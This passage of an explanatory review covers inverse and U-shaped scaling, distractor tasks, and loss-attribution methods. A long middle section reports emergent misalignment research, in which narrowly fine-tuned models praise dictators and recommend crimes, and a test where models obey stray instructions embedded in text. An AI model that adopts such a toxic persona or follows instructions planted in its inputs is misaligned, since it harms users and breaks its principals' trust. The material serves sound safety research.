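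Exact-match scoring did not cause the split. The runs still formed two groups when the researchers scored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens.

To test language models without training each one from scratch, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and randomised the last attention layer and the output layer. They then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 randomisations. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the smaller models split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at or above 25 per cent, the score for guessing. The larger models consistently scored around 25 per cent or higher. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, so reaching 25 per cent is a modest success. Randomising the end of a trained network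 also differs from training a new one, and the experiment does not show that the jumps reported in 2022 arose in this way.

These results also don't show what failed runs are missing compared with successful ones. One possibility is the attention patterns that Pythia models of the same size learned at different times.

Random variation between training runs can also produce a U-shape. In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds per model size, and tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. As they widened a four-layer network, average accuracy fell and then rose, but the average among runs that scored at least 50 per cent rose throughout. The overall average dipped because a smaller share of runs reached 50 per cent at intermediate widths.

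Suppose 60 per cent of narrow networks succeed, with an average score of 70, compared with 30 per cent of medium networks, averaging 85, and 80 per cent of wide ones, averaging 95. If failures score zero, the overall averages are 42, 25.5 and 76. This explains the shape of the curve but not why medium networks fail more often. Adding layers instead of width produced no such dip.

### Distractor tasks

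A different explanation of U-shaped curves is that models of different sizes are in effect doing different tasks. The eleven tasks used to test PaLM, on which larger models had done worse, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with 99 submissions. *Inverse Scaling* sorts the winners by four likely causes:

- The model prefers a memorised phrase to the instructions in the prompt.
- The model imitates undesirable patterns in its training text.
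- The prompt contains an easy distractor task that the model can confuse with the real one.
- The worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

In their study of PaLM, Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks could explain the U-shapes more generally. Small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so they score around chance. Medium-sized models learn the distractor task and do worse. Large models learn to ignore it and do the real task.

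One of the prize-winning tasks takes ordinary multiple-choice questions and inserts "not" after "is". A model that overlooks the "not" will choose the wrong answer more often the better it knows the subject. Suppose each question has two options. Let a be the probability that the model knows the answer to the original question, in the sense of picking it correctly, and n the probability that it takes account of the "not". If these are independent:

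accuracy = na + (1 − n)(1 − a)

| Model (invented figures) | a | n | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Large | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Largest | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Both abilities improve at every step, but accuracy falls by almost half before it recovers. In reality, accuracy on this task recovered only to about chance, even for the best PaLM model.

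Wei, Kim and colleagues call the hypothesis speculative and did not test it directly, but they have some indirect evidence. On the four tasks where PaLM's performance was still declining at the largest size, adding one worked example to the prompt made the curve U-shaped or flat. The example could have helped the model see which task to do, as the hypothesis suggests, but it could also have helped in other ways, such as by showing the expected form of the answer. They also point out that measuring the distractor task separately would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks may help each other as well as compete. Both effects appear in the formula, where knowing the original answer lowers accuracy when the model overlooks the "not" and raises it when the model notices it.

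### Opposite trends that cancel out

A flat curve may also combine opposite trends. Wu and Lo divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models got larger, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving.

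In an invented example with four model sizes, the easy questions score 60, 68, 62 and 80, and the hard ones score 20, 12, 20 and 50. The averages are 40, 40, 41 and 65, which looks like a plateau followed by a jump. The researchers found opposing trends on six tasks, though their strength varied.

They suggest that distractor tasks cause the early decline on hard questions. One such question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", but small models gave it an average probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. But overlooking the negation would not explain why they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever".

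Wu and Lo's sorting of the questions may also have contributed to the pattern. They defined difficulty by the scores of the models below the jump, so a question could count as easy because those models favoured the right option for an unrelated reason. In their easy example, the right answer is A, and the average probabilities fall steadily from A to D. In the heat question, the right answer is D, which is again the least favoured option. A bias towards earlier letters could make the first question look easy and the second look hard, although two examples are too few to tell how common this is.

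The researchers compare the rise, fall and second rise on easy questions to double descent. The curves have similar shapes, but they did not show that these models were near the point of fitting all their training data, which is where test error peaks in double descent for regression.

Wu and Lo fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the jump, and averaged the two. On three tasks, this predicted the later rise in accuracy better than a standard S-shaped curve did. However, they chose the cut-off by looking at where accuracy jumped, so they have not shown that the method can predict when a jump is near.

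### Newer models and longer reasoning

Performance can still fall with size in recent models. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task such as translating a text that contained three stray notes resembling instructions, for example "Output as JSON". A model passed only if it did the task, ignored all three notes and kept the right format. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6 per cent at 235 billion.

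The largest Qwen3 models also have a different architecture, in which only some parameters are active for each token, so size may not account for the whole drop. The decline isn't inevitable, since training the 8-billion-parameter model to ignore such notes raised its pass rate from 54 to 66 per cent on prompts with the instruction and text in one message. Leading models from other companies generally did better than Qwen3, though none ignored the notes reliably.

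Reasoning length is a separate variable because it can be changed without changing the model. In the same test, switching on reasoning worsened the results of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token, but improved those of the three models that use only some.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning reduces accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. When the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90. They also tested DeepSeek R1 without specifying a reasoning length. With five distracting statements, its accuracy was about 70 per cent on its shortest answers and 30 per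 cent on its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because a model may reason for longer on questions it was already likely to get wrong.

Longer reasoning caused little decline in performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Gema and colleagues conclude that increasing model size and increasing reasoning length cause different kinds of failure. Evidence about one should not count as confirmation of the other.

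### No distractor located inside a network

The explanations in this debate split the score into tokens, the runs into successes and failures, or the test into easy and hard questions. These splits can account for much of a curve's shape, and in the counting task they show that the successful runs never got worse on average. But none identifies a part of the network that differs between small and large models.

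The part of their work that Su and colleagues call a mechanistic analysis only compares the probabilities that models assign to distracted answers, which followed the stray notes, and good answers, which ignored them. It uses perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for more probable text. Su and colleagues divided the perplexity of the distracted answers by that of the good ones. This ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter one, so the difference was smaller in larger models. However, the largest Qwen3 model wrote all the distracted answers, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the good ones. Larger Qwen3 models might assign the distracted answers a higher probability partly because those answers resemble their own output.

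None of these studies has located a distractor computation inside a model. Dahiya and Blondin came closest when they traced the dip on the naming task to a set of copying heads, but that dip occurs during training rather than across model sizes. Researchers could run a similar test for negated questions by looking in a medium-sized model for components that promote the answer to the question without the negation, then checking whether removing them brings accuracy back up to chance. Finding out how a larger model avoids the error would be harder. Researchers cannot copy a head's parameters directly between networks of different widths, so they would have to match components by function and test them separately in each model.

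## Sudden broad misbehaviour during narrow fine-tuning

Components are much easier to match between a fine-tuned model and the model it started as. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it one skill. *Emergent misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that teaching a model one narrow fault could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A misaligned answer is one that conflicts with human values, such as a recommendation to commit a crime. The broad behaviour is called "emergent" because the training data did not teach it, and the term applies whether the behaviour appears suddenly or gradually.

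### A narrow fault with broad effects

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Another language model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

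The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 per cent of answers to 48 pre-registered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards for the interesting behaviour they produced.

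Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on insecure code mostly did not either when the requests presented it as material for a security course. That code was almost identical to the original insecure code, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect, which seems to depend on what they imply about the author's intentions.

The effect also occurs without code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of correct answers did not.

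### An adapter with only one direction

Ordinary fine-tuning can change billions of parameters at once, which makes the change hard to follow. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They used adapters, which leave the original weight matrix W frozen and train a small addition to it. With a rank-1 adapter, the matrix turns an input x into:

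new output = Wx + s(a · x)b

Training adjusts only the vectors a and b, while s is a fixed scale. The adapter adds the direction b to the matrix's output, and a determines which inputs trigger this addition. A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has about 26 million numbers, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 10,240. Because the adapter can change the matrix's output only along b, researchers can see when that direction changes.

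According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues also produced 14-billion-parameter models that gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent. They reported a sharp transition during training, and the adapter's direction rotated during the same short period.

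Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how to measure such a turn. If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, then:

turn at step t = cosine between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

A vector that keeps moving in a straight line scores −1, a right-angled turn scores 0, and a complete reversal scores +1.

When Rao and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, this score spiked near step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds of training, the score rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. However, the misalignment scores they cite for comparison come from a run with larger, rank-32 adapters, so this is weak evidence against a link. Even a perfect match in timing would not show that the turn caused the misbehaviour. Researchers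 could test that by freezing the adapter's direction before the turn and training only its strength.

A small adapter may also make the effect more likely. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 1.3 per cent at rank 64, and was about 0.3 per cent with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity for a dedicated solution to the coding task, so training falls back on a tendency the model already has. The pattern did not appear in their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. It also depends on the training data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22 per cent misaligned answers.

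### How abrupt the change is

The cut-off at 30 can make a steady decline in alignment scores look sudden. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. As their average falls in equal steps from 75 to 60, 45, 30 and 15, the share of answers scoring below 30 rises from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16, 50 and 84 per cent.

Nadaf therefore used a continuous measure, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The direction of the first training step predicted much of how far this measure later moved on each group of questions, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The predicted movement was complete by step 20, with almost none added in the next 355 steps. But most of this early shift was not specific to the insecure-code dataset, because the measure also rose when the training data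 presented the same code as educational.

Other results look more gradual. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that each halving of the training loss usually added a roughly similar amount of misalignment. Even with this smooth relation, misalignment can jump over time if the loss falls quickly.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a clearer delay in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. Versions trained on insecure and secure code were about equally aligned until step 8 of 40, by which point the insecure-code version had learned 93 per cent of its task. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In runs trained on bad medical advice, the average was only 39 per cent. These onsets are approximate,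 because Schreiber and Goldstein dated them by statistical significance and could have missed a small earlier change.

### How much of the change in outputs is misalignment

Fine-tuning also changes the style and length of a model's answers. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) measures how much of the total change in outputs is captured by named properties such as alignment or verbosity. It borrows the idea of order parameters from physics, where they are the few quantities used to describe a system with very many parts and capture what distinguishes its phases (*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, 2024).

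A simplified calculation shows what such a share means. The table gives invented percentages for four kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and harmless | 80 | 16 | −64 |
| Long and harmless | 20 | 64 | +44 |
| Short and harmful | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Long and harmful | 0 | 16 | +16 |

One measure of the total change is the percentage of answers that would have to move to another row, which is 64. Sorting the answers by length alone gives 60, because the share of short answers falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Sorting them by harm alone gives 20. Length therefore captures 94 per cent of the change and harm captures 31 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many answers changed in both respects.

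According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found that changes in alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total shift, and that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A large internal change during fine-tuning may therefore have little to do with misalignment, although even a small amount of misalignment matters because a few harmful answers can do damage.

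This method divides up the behaviour without identifying the mechanism. The table would look the same whether one direction inside the network made answers both longer and more harmful, or two separate components each caused one of these changes. Distinguishing these cases requires interventions on the network.

### Features that resemble characters

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal change with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

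activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength on a particular token. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder, which had 2.1 million features, on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for text from the model's original training data. They then measured each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 candidates based on the increase.

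Wang and colleagues next steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every token. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Adding any of these features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models less so. The most powerful feature was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona. Several others responded to sarcasm.

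They propose that the original training teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the fine-tuning loss by making bad code or bad advice more probable, but it also makes the character's other habits more probable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with one feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned them almost to their original rates of misalignment.

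No single feature accounts for everything the misaligned models do. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were bad. The feature could therefore serve as an early warning, but a rise in its activity alone does not show that a model will misbehave.

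A little further training reversed the behaviour. After 35 steps on secure code, or about 120 examples, only 0.1 per cent of the misaligned GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, the figure was 0.5 per cent. Rao and colleagues' own model recovered similarly quickly, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. They found that much of this apparent immunity arose because their safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. That flaw was in their own data, so it does not undermine the reversal in GPT-4o, but it shows that such tests can easily measure something other than alignment.

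### Whether the direction causes the change

To find out whether a persona comes before the misalignment, Nadaf extracted one from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The differences in its activations gave a subspace, meaning a small set of directions, which was largely shared across four subjects. Nadaf then intervened on it at different times:

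| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model | Up to 45.4% |
| Subspace removed after fine-tuning | 36% fewer |

Adding the subspace is enough to cause misalignment, and adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning reduces misalignment by about a third, with a 95 per cent interval from 17 to 52 per cent. The rest may arise through other mechanisms, or other components may compensate for the removal. Similarly, Drake and Eberstadt reduced misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent by ablating a direction in a misaligned model.

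Misalignment dropped to zero when the subspace was removed, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself. Removing the subspace may have prevented it from playing any bad character, leaving no narrow lesson to generalise. The drop therefore doesn't prove that misalignment needs this subspace in order to form. Drake and Eberstadt also found that steering away from their persona direction throughout training on bad medical advice raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24 to 50 per cent, while steering in random directions did not. One possible reason is that training compensates for the subtraction and overshoots.

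Most of the weight change also lies outside the direction that carries the behaviour. Nadaf found that the persona component made up 0.3 per cent of the total weight change, and subtracting it did not make the models less misaligned. Preventing updates along the subspace while leaving the activations alone had almost no effect either. The models gave misaligned answers 26.6 per cent of the time, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction.

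Adding a persona direction produces misalignment and removing it reduces misalignment, so the direction causes part of the behaviour in the models researchers have tested. They have not shown that it accounts for the whole change, or identified which weight changes activate it.

### Failed replications and rival explanations

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested showed it with both random seeds, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Drake and Eberstadt's results with small adapters show that smaller models can be affected too. Bad medical advice affected all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, but many of the test questions were about harm and safety, so this generalisation is less surprising.

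Models trained on the educational control are not always less misaligned than those trained on insecure code. In Nadaf's experiments, the insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. Misalignment may also not require faulty data. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences made 5.9 per cent of coherent answers misaligned. Low rates like these are therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred malicious intent from its training data.

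Some of the apparent misalignment may also be lost ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that all became less coherent after fine-tuning. It warns that a less capable model can score worse on alignment even if its disposition has not changed.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that initially better-aligned models deteriorated more, as this explanation predicts. But Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code moved instruction-tuned models about equally far back towards their state before instruction tuning. Only insecure code, taught through an adapter, also moved them towards the misaligned persona. Weakened safety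 training may contribute to the broad misbehaviour, but it does not produce it by itself.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that a model loses its ability to keep different characters distinct, instead of switching to a malicious one. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its original answers when it plays various characters. If the model still became malicious while keeping those characters distinct, losing this ability would not be necessary to explain the change.

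## Dividing a change in loss or output into contributions

Linear regression has an exact formula that splits its test error into terms, and the waves in the modular addition network nearly give one for its logits. Most networks have no such formula, but researchers can still divide up a change because a transformer's final state is a sum of component outputs, and the change in its weights over training is a sum of small steps. They can make the contributions add up to the total, but the size of each one depends partly on convention.

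### Adding up a logit

A token's logit measures how far the final state, after the last normalisation, points along that token's output vector. Each component's share is therefore:

contribution to the logit = (component's output · token's output vector) / s

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and s is the scale by which the normalisation divides the final state. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. The scale depends on all the components together, so the contributions add up to the logit only if each uses the value of s from the complete run.

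*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies this method to language models that write a word the prompt tells them to avoid. In the last layers, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit and the MLP blocks raised it, whether or not the model wrote the word. Both contributed to the difference between failures and successes, the MLP blocks more than attention.

Comparing checkpoints takes more care, because s and the output vectors also change during training. Suppose a head contributes 6 before division by s at both checkpoints, while other components grow and raise s from 2 to 3. The head's contribution after division falls from 3 to 2, although its output is the same.

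The method also leaves out any effect a component has through later layers. In the invented example about the capital of France, an MLP block supplied "Paris". Suppose the block can do so only if an earlier head passes it the word "France". The head writes nothing in the direction of "Paris", so its contribution is counted as zero. If the head learned to do this late in training, direct logit attribution would assign the whole rise to the MLP block, even though the block's parameters might not have changed.

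*TuCo* (2025) writes each layer's output in a fine-tuned model as the exact sum of what the original layer would give for the same input and what fine-tuning has added. But the input to a later layer already includes what fine-tuning added in earlier layers, so the "original" part is not what the original model would have computed from the prompt.

### Adding up a fall in the loss

To connect a change with training itself, researchers can divide the loss among the parameters that moved. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, call their method Loss Change Allocation. Over a small step:

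change in loss ≈ sum over parameters of (gradient × change in the parameter)

Adding these products along the whole training path, in small enough steps, gives the total change in loss. A term is negative if the parameter's movement lowered the loss and positive if it raised it. A parameter contributes nothing if it stays still or if its gradient is zero.

In an invented example, the loss is ½x² + 2y², so the gradient is x for parameter x and 4y for parameter y. The network starts at x = 4 and y = 1. An ordinary gradient descent step carries y past its best value of zero, and momentum from that step carries it further.

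| Step | Movement of (x, y) | Contribution of x | Contribution of y | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) to (2.4, −0.6) | −5.12 | −1.28 | −6.40 |
| 2 | (2.4, −0.6) to (2, −1) | −0.88 | +1.28 | +0.40 |
| Both | (4, 1) to (2, −1) | −6.00 | 0.00 | −6.00 |

Overall, y moves as far as x does but contributes nothing, because it ends as far from its best value as it began.

The table uses the average gradient over each step. The gradient at the start of step 1 would give −6.4 for each parameter, or −12.8 in total, which is twice the actual fall in loss. In real networks, Lan and colleagues overstated the fall by 75 to 4,250 per cent when they used only the gradient at the start of each step. They therefore combined the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, using shorter steps where necessary, which brought the sums within 0.3 per cent of the true change.

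In tests on small image classifiers, only 50 to 58 per cent of the parameters that had any effect in a typical step lowered the loss, and most parameters alternated between lowering and raising it. In a 20-layer network, the first and last layers raised the loss overall in ten runs.

Freezing layers whose changes raised the loss does not always improve training. When the researchers froze the last layer at its random starting values, the final loss improved. When they froze the first layer, the other layers contributed less and the final loss was no better. The allocation therefore describes what happened in one run but does not predict what would have happened if a layer had stayed fixed.

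The researchers suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes elsewhere in the network. Momentum makes each update depend partly on old gradients, so they reduced it for that layer alone. The layer's contribution moved steadily from raising the loss to lowering it, while neighbouring layers began to raise it. Changing one layer's settings can therefore also change how much other layers contribute to the loss change.

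### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

The contributions also depend on the directions along which movement is measured, and individual weights may be the wrong choice. In step 1 of the example, x and y both fell by 1.6, so the network moved along a diagonal. If one measures movement along the two diagonals instead of along x and y, one diagonal accounts for the whole change of −6.4 and the other for none.

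In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) use a method called POLCA to look for skills. It divides the change in loss by direction and by individual example. During training, they collect the directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature. For each example and direction, they multiply the gradient along the direction by the network's movement along it, add a correction for curvature, and keep a running total. They then group examples whose totals change similarly over training.

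Jumps along different directions can add up to a smooth loss curve on a single example, just as jumps in different skills can add up to a smooth average loss. If changes along five directions each lower an example's loss by 1, one at each of five successive checkpoints, the total falls in a straight line.

The researchers first trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched positions in the answer, but no group consisted mainly of carries. POLCA separated the carries much better:

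| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

A hidden breakthrough here is one whose sharpest bend comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss is already flat.

They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's opening clause. Along another direction, the loss moved one way on noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the opposite way on similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list, so averaging over both groups would hide much of the change.

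POLCA gives only a partial account of the loss. It covers 50 directions in an arithmetic model with 9 million parameters. Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded directions along which the average loss rose and, for each remaining direction, examples whose loss rose along it. On average, this removed 2,361 of the 5,000 digits. This filtering is reasonable when looking for skills, but a term-by-term account has to keep the contributions that made performance worse.

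The choice of directions also affects how many breakthroughs appear. With random directions, the best group was still 90 per cent carries, but only 3.1 per cent of groups had a hidden breakthrough. The evidence that carrying is a distinct skill is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of breakthroughs. Researchers would have to block movement along one of these directions during training to show that a model needs it to learn to carry.

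### Why separate effects need not add up

Suppose a behaviour depends on two quantities through f = ab, and training takes them from (1, 1) to (2, 3). The value of f rises from 1 to 6, a change of 5. Changing a alone gives 2, a rise of 1, and changing b alone gives 3, a rise of 2. The remaining 2 appears only when both change, and is called their interaction:

interaction = joint change − (change from a alone + change from b alone) = 5 − (1 + 2) = 2

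There are several ways to deal with the interaction, and each requires a choice that the function itself does not settle.

| Method | Credit to a | Credit to b | Separate interaction | What is conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change each alone from the start | 1 | 2 | +2 | Measuring from the start |
| Undo each alone from the end | 3 | 4 | −2 | Measuring from the end |
| Change a, then b | 1 | 4 | None | The order |
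| Change b, then a | 3 | 2 | None | The order |
| Average the two orders | 2 | 3 | None | Giving both orders equal weight |
| Integrate along a straight line | 2 | 3 | None | The path |
| Integrate with most of b's change late | 1.67 | 3.33 | None | The path |

In the last row, a = 1 + t and b = 1 + 2t² as t goes from 0 to 1. Game theorists call the average over orders the Shapley value. Here it gives the same result as the straight line, but the two can differ for other functions. Loss Change Allocation uses the path that training took, so two runs that reached the same parameters by different paths could receive different allocations.

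Transplanting a mature component into an early network measures its effect at the start of the change, while ablating it in the finished network is similar to measuring its effect at the end. The two measurements can differ greatly when a jump depends on a product. In the toy model of induction heads, three numbers grow from 0.1 to 1, so their product rises from 0.001 to 1. Raising one of them to 1 at the start adds only 0.009 to the product. The three separate gains total 0.027 of a 0.999 change, so about 97 per cent of the change is interaction. Returning any one of the numbers to 0.1 at the end reduces the product by 0.9. A researcher could therefore conclude from transplants alone that each part hardly matters, or from ablations alone that each is responsible for nearly all of the change.

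Redundancy has the opposite effect. In the earlier example where either of two heads could supply a landmark's location, removing one changed nothing, while removing both lowered the logit difference by 8. The entire drop is therefore due to the interaction between the two heads. Self-repair also causes interactions.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, warn that researchers who do not measure interactions are assuming that those interactions are zero. Their method measures everything relative to averages over a set of inputs. It divides an output into an overall average, a term for each input or component alone, and terms for pairs and larger groups. For example, if the output is the product ab, and a and b vary independently and both average 1, the interaction at a = 2 and b = 3 is (2 − 1)(3 − 1) = 2. The choice of input set is a matter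 of convention, and a different set would have different averages and so give different terms.

Measuring every interaction takes a lot of computation. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, in addition to larger groups. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation, in which a set of components is ablated together and the effect is compared with the sum of the separate effects. If the two differ, some of the components interact, though the check doesn't identify which ones. Equal values mean either that there are no interactions or that the interactions cancel out.

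*Where Position Matters* (2026) uses the same comparison when it reduces the position encoding in chosen layers of a transformer. Its interaction term is the change in loss from reducing the encoding in those layers together, minus the sum of the changes from reducing it in each layer alone. It measures every change from the model with full encoding in every layer, so that a difference in starting point isn't mistaken for an interaction.

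### Measures that do not list parts

Some measures of training describe the whole network with one number. The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models where different parameters can produce the same function. It measures how quickly the range of good parameter settings shrinks as one demands a loss closer to the local minimum. If ε is the extra loss allowed, then, apart from a slower logarithmic factor:

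volume of nearby settings within ε of the minimum ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. If the loss is x² + y², the allowed settings fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (x + y)², x and y can change by equal and opposite amounts without changing the loss, so the allowed settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = ½. A lower coefficient means a less complex solution, because the parameters can vary in more ways without harming performance.

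Researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near the current ones and measuring how much the loss typically rises. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that the estimate assumes the network is at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They cannot verify the estimated values in transformers, but they expect the ranking of heads to be right.

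They also refined the measure by varying one head's weights while keeping the rest fixed, and by measuring the loss on only one kind of text. They applied both refinements to a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. The measure followed similar curves through training for heads with the same function. It was lower for heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, than for heads that memorised common token sequences.

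The transformer's two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary text, but one had a higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. As expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters for that head than for the other.

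The refined measures can therefore help locate a component and give evidence of what it does, but their values are not contributions that add up to a total. In the example with (x + y)², the coefficient is ½ when either parameter varies with the other fixed, and it is still ½ when both vary.

The prediction about code concerned a head that already existed. Forecasting a sudden change is harder, and Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can do it. Researchers have instead matched bends in its curve to events they already knew about, such as the formation of induction heads. Suppose a curve has 20 bends and three of them coincide with transitions. All three transitions could be matched to a bend afterwards, but anyone who had treated every bend as a warning would have raised 17 false alarms. To test the coefficient as a forecast, researchers must decide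 which bends count before they know the outcome, and record false alarms as well as successes.

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, proposes a different measure, based on gradients. He assigns each parameter's gradient to a point on a graph. Points with unusually large gradients pass part of them to their neighbours, which can set off a cascade. The measure is the exponent D in:

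size of the largest cascade ∝ (number of parameters)^D

D was about 0.90 before the networks learned their task and about 1.20 afterwards. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold would thus make the largest cascade about 8 times as large before learning and about 16 times as large after it. Random, independent gradients gave a D of 0.99, so D rose from below this value to above it.

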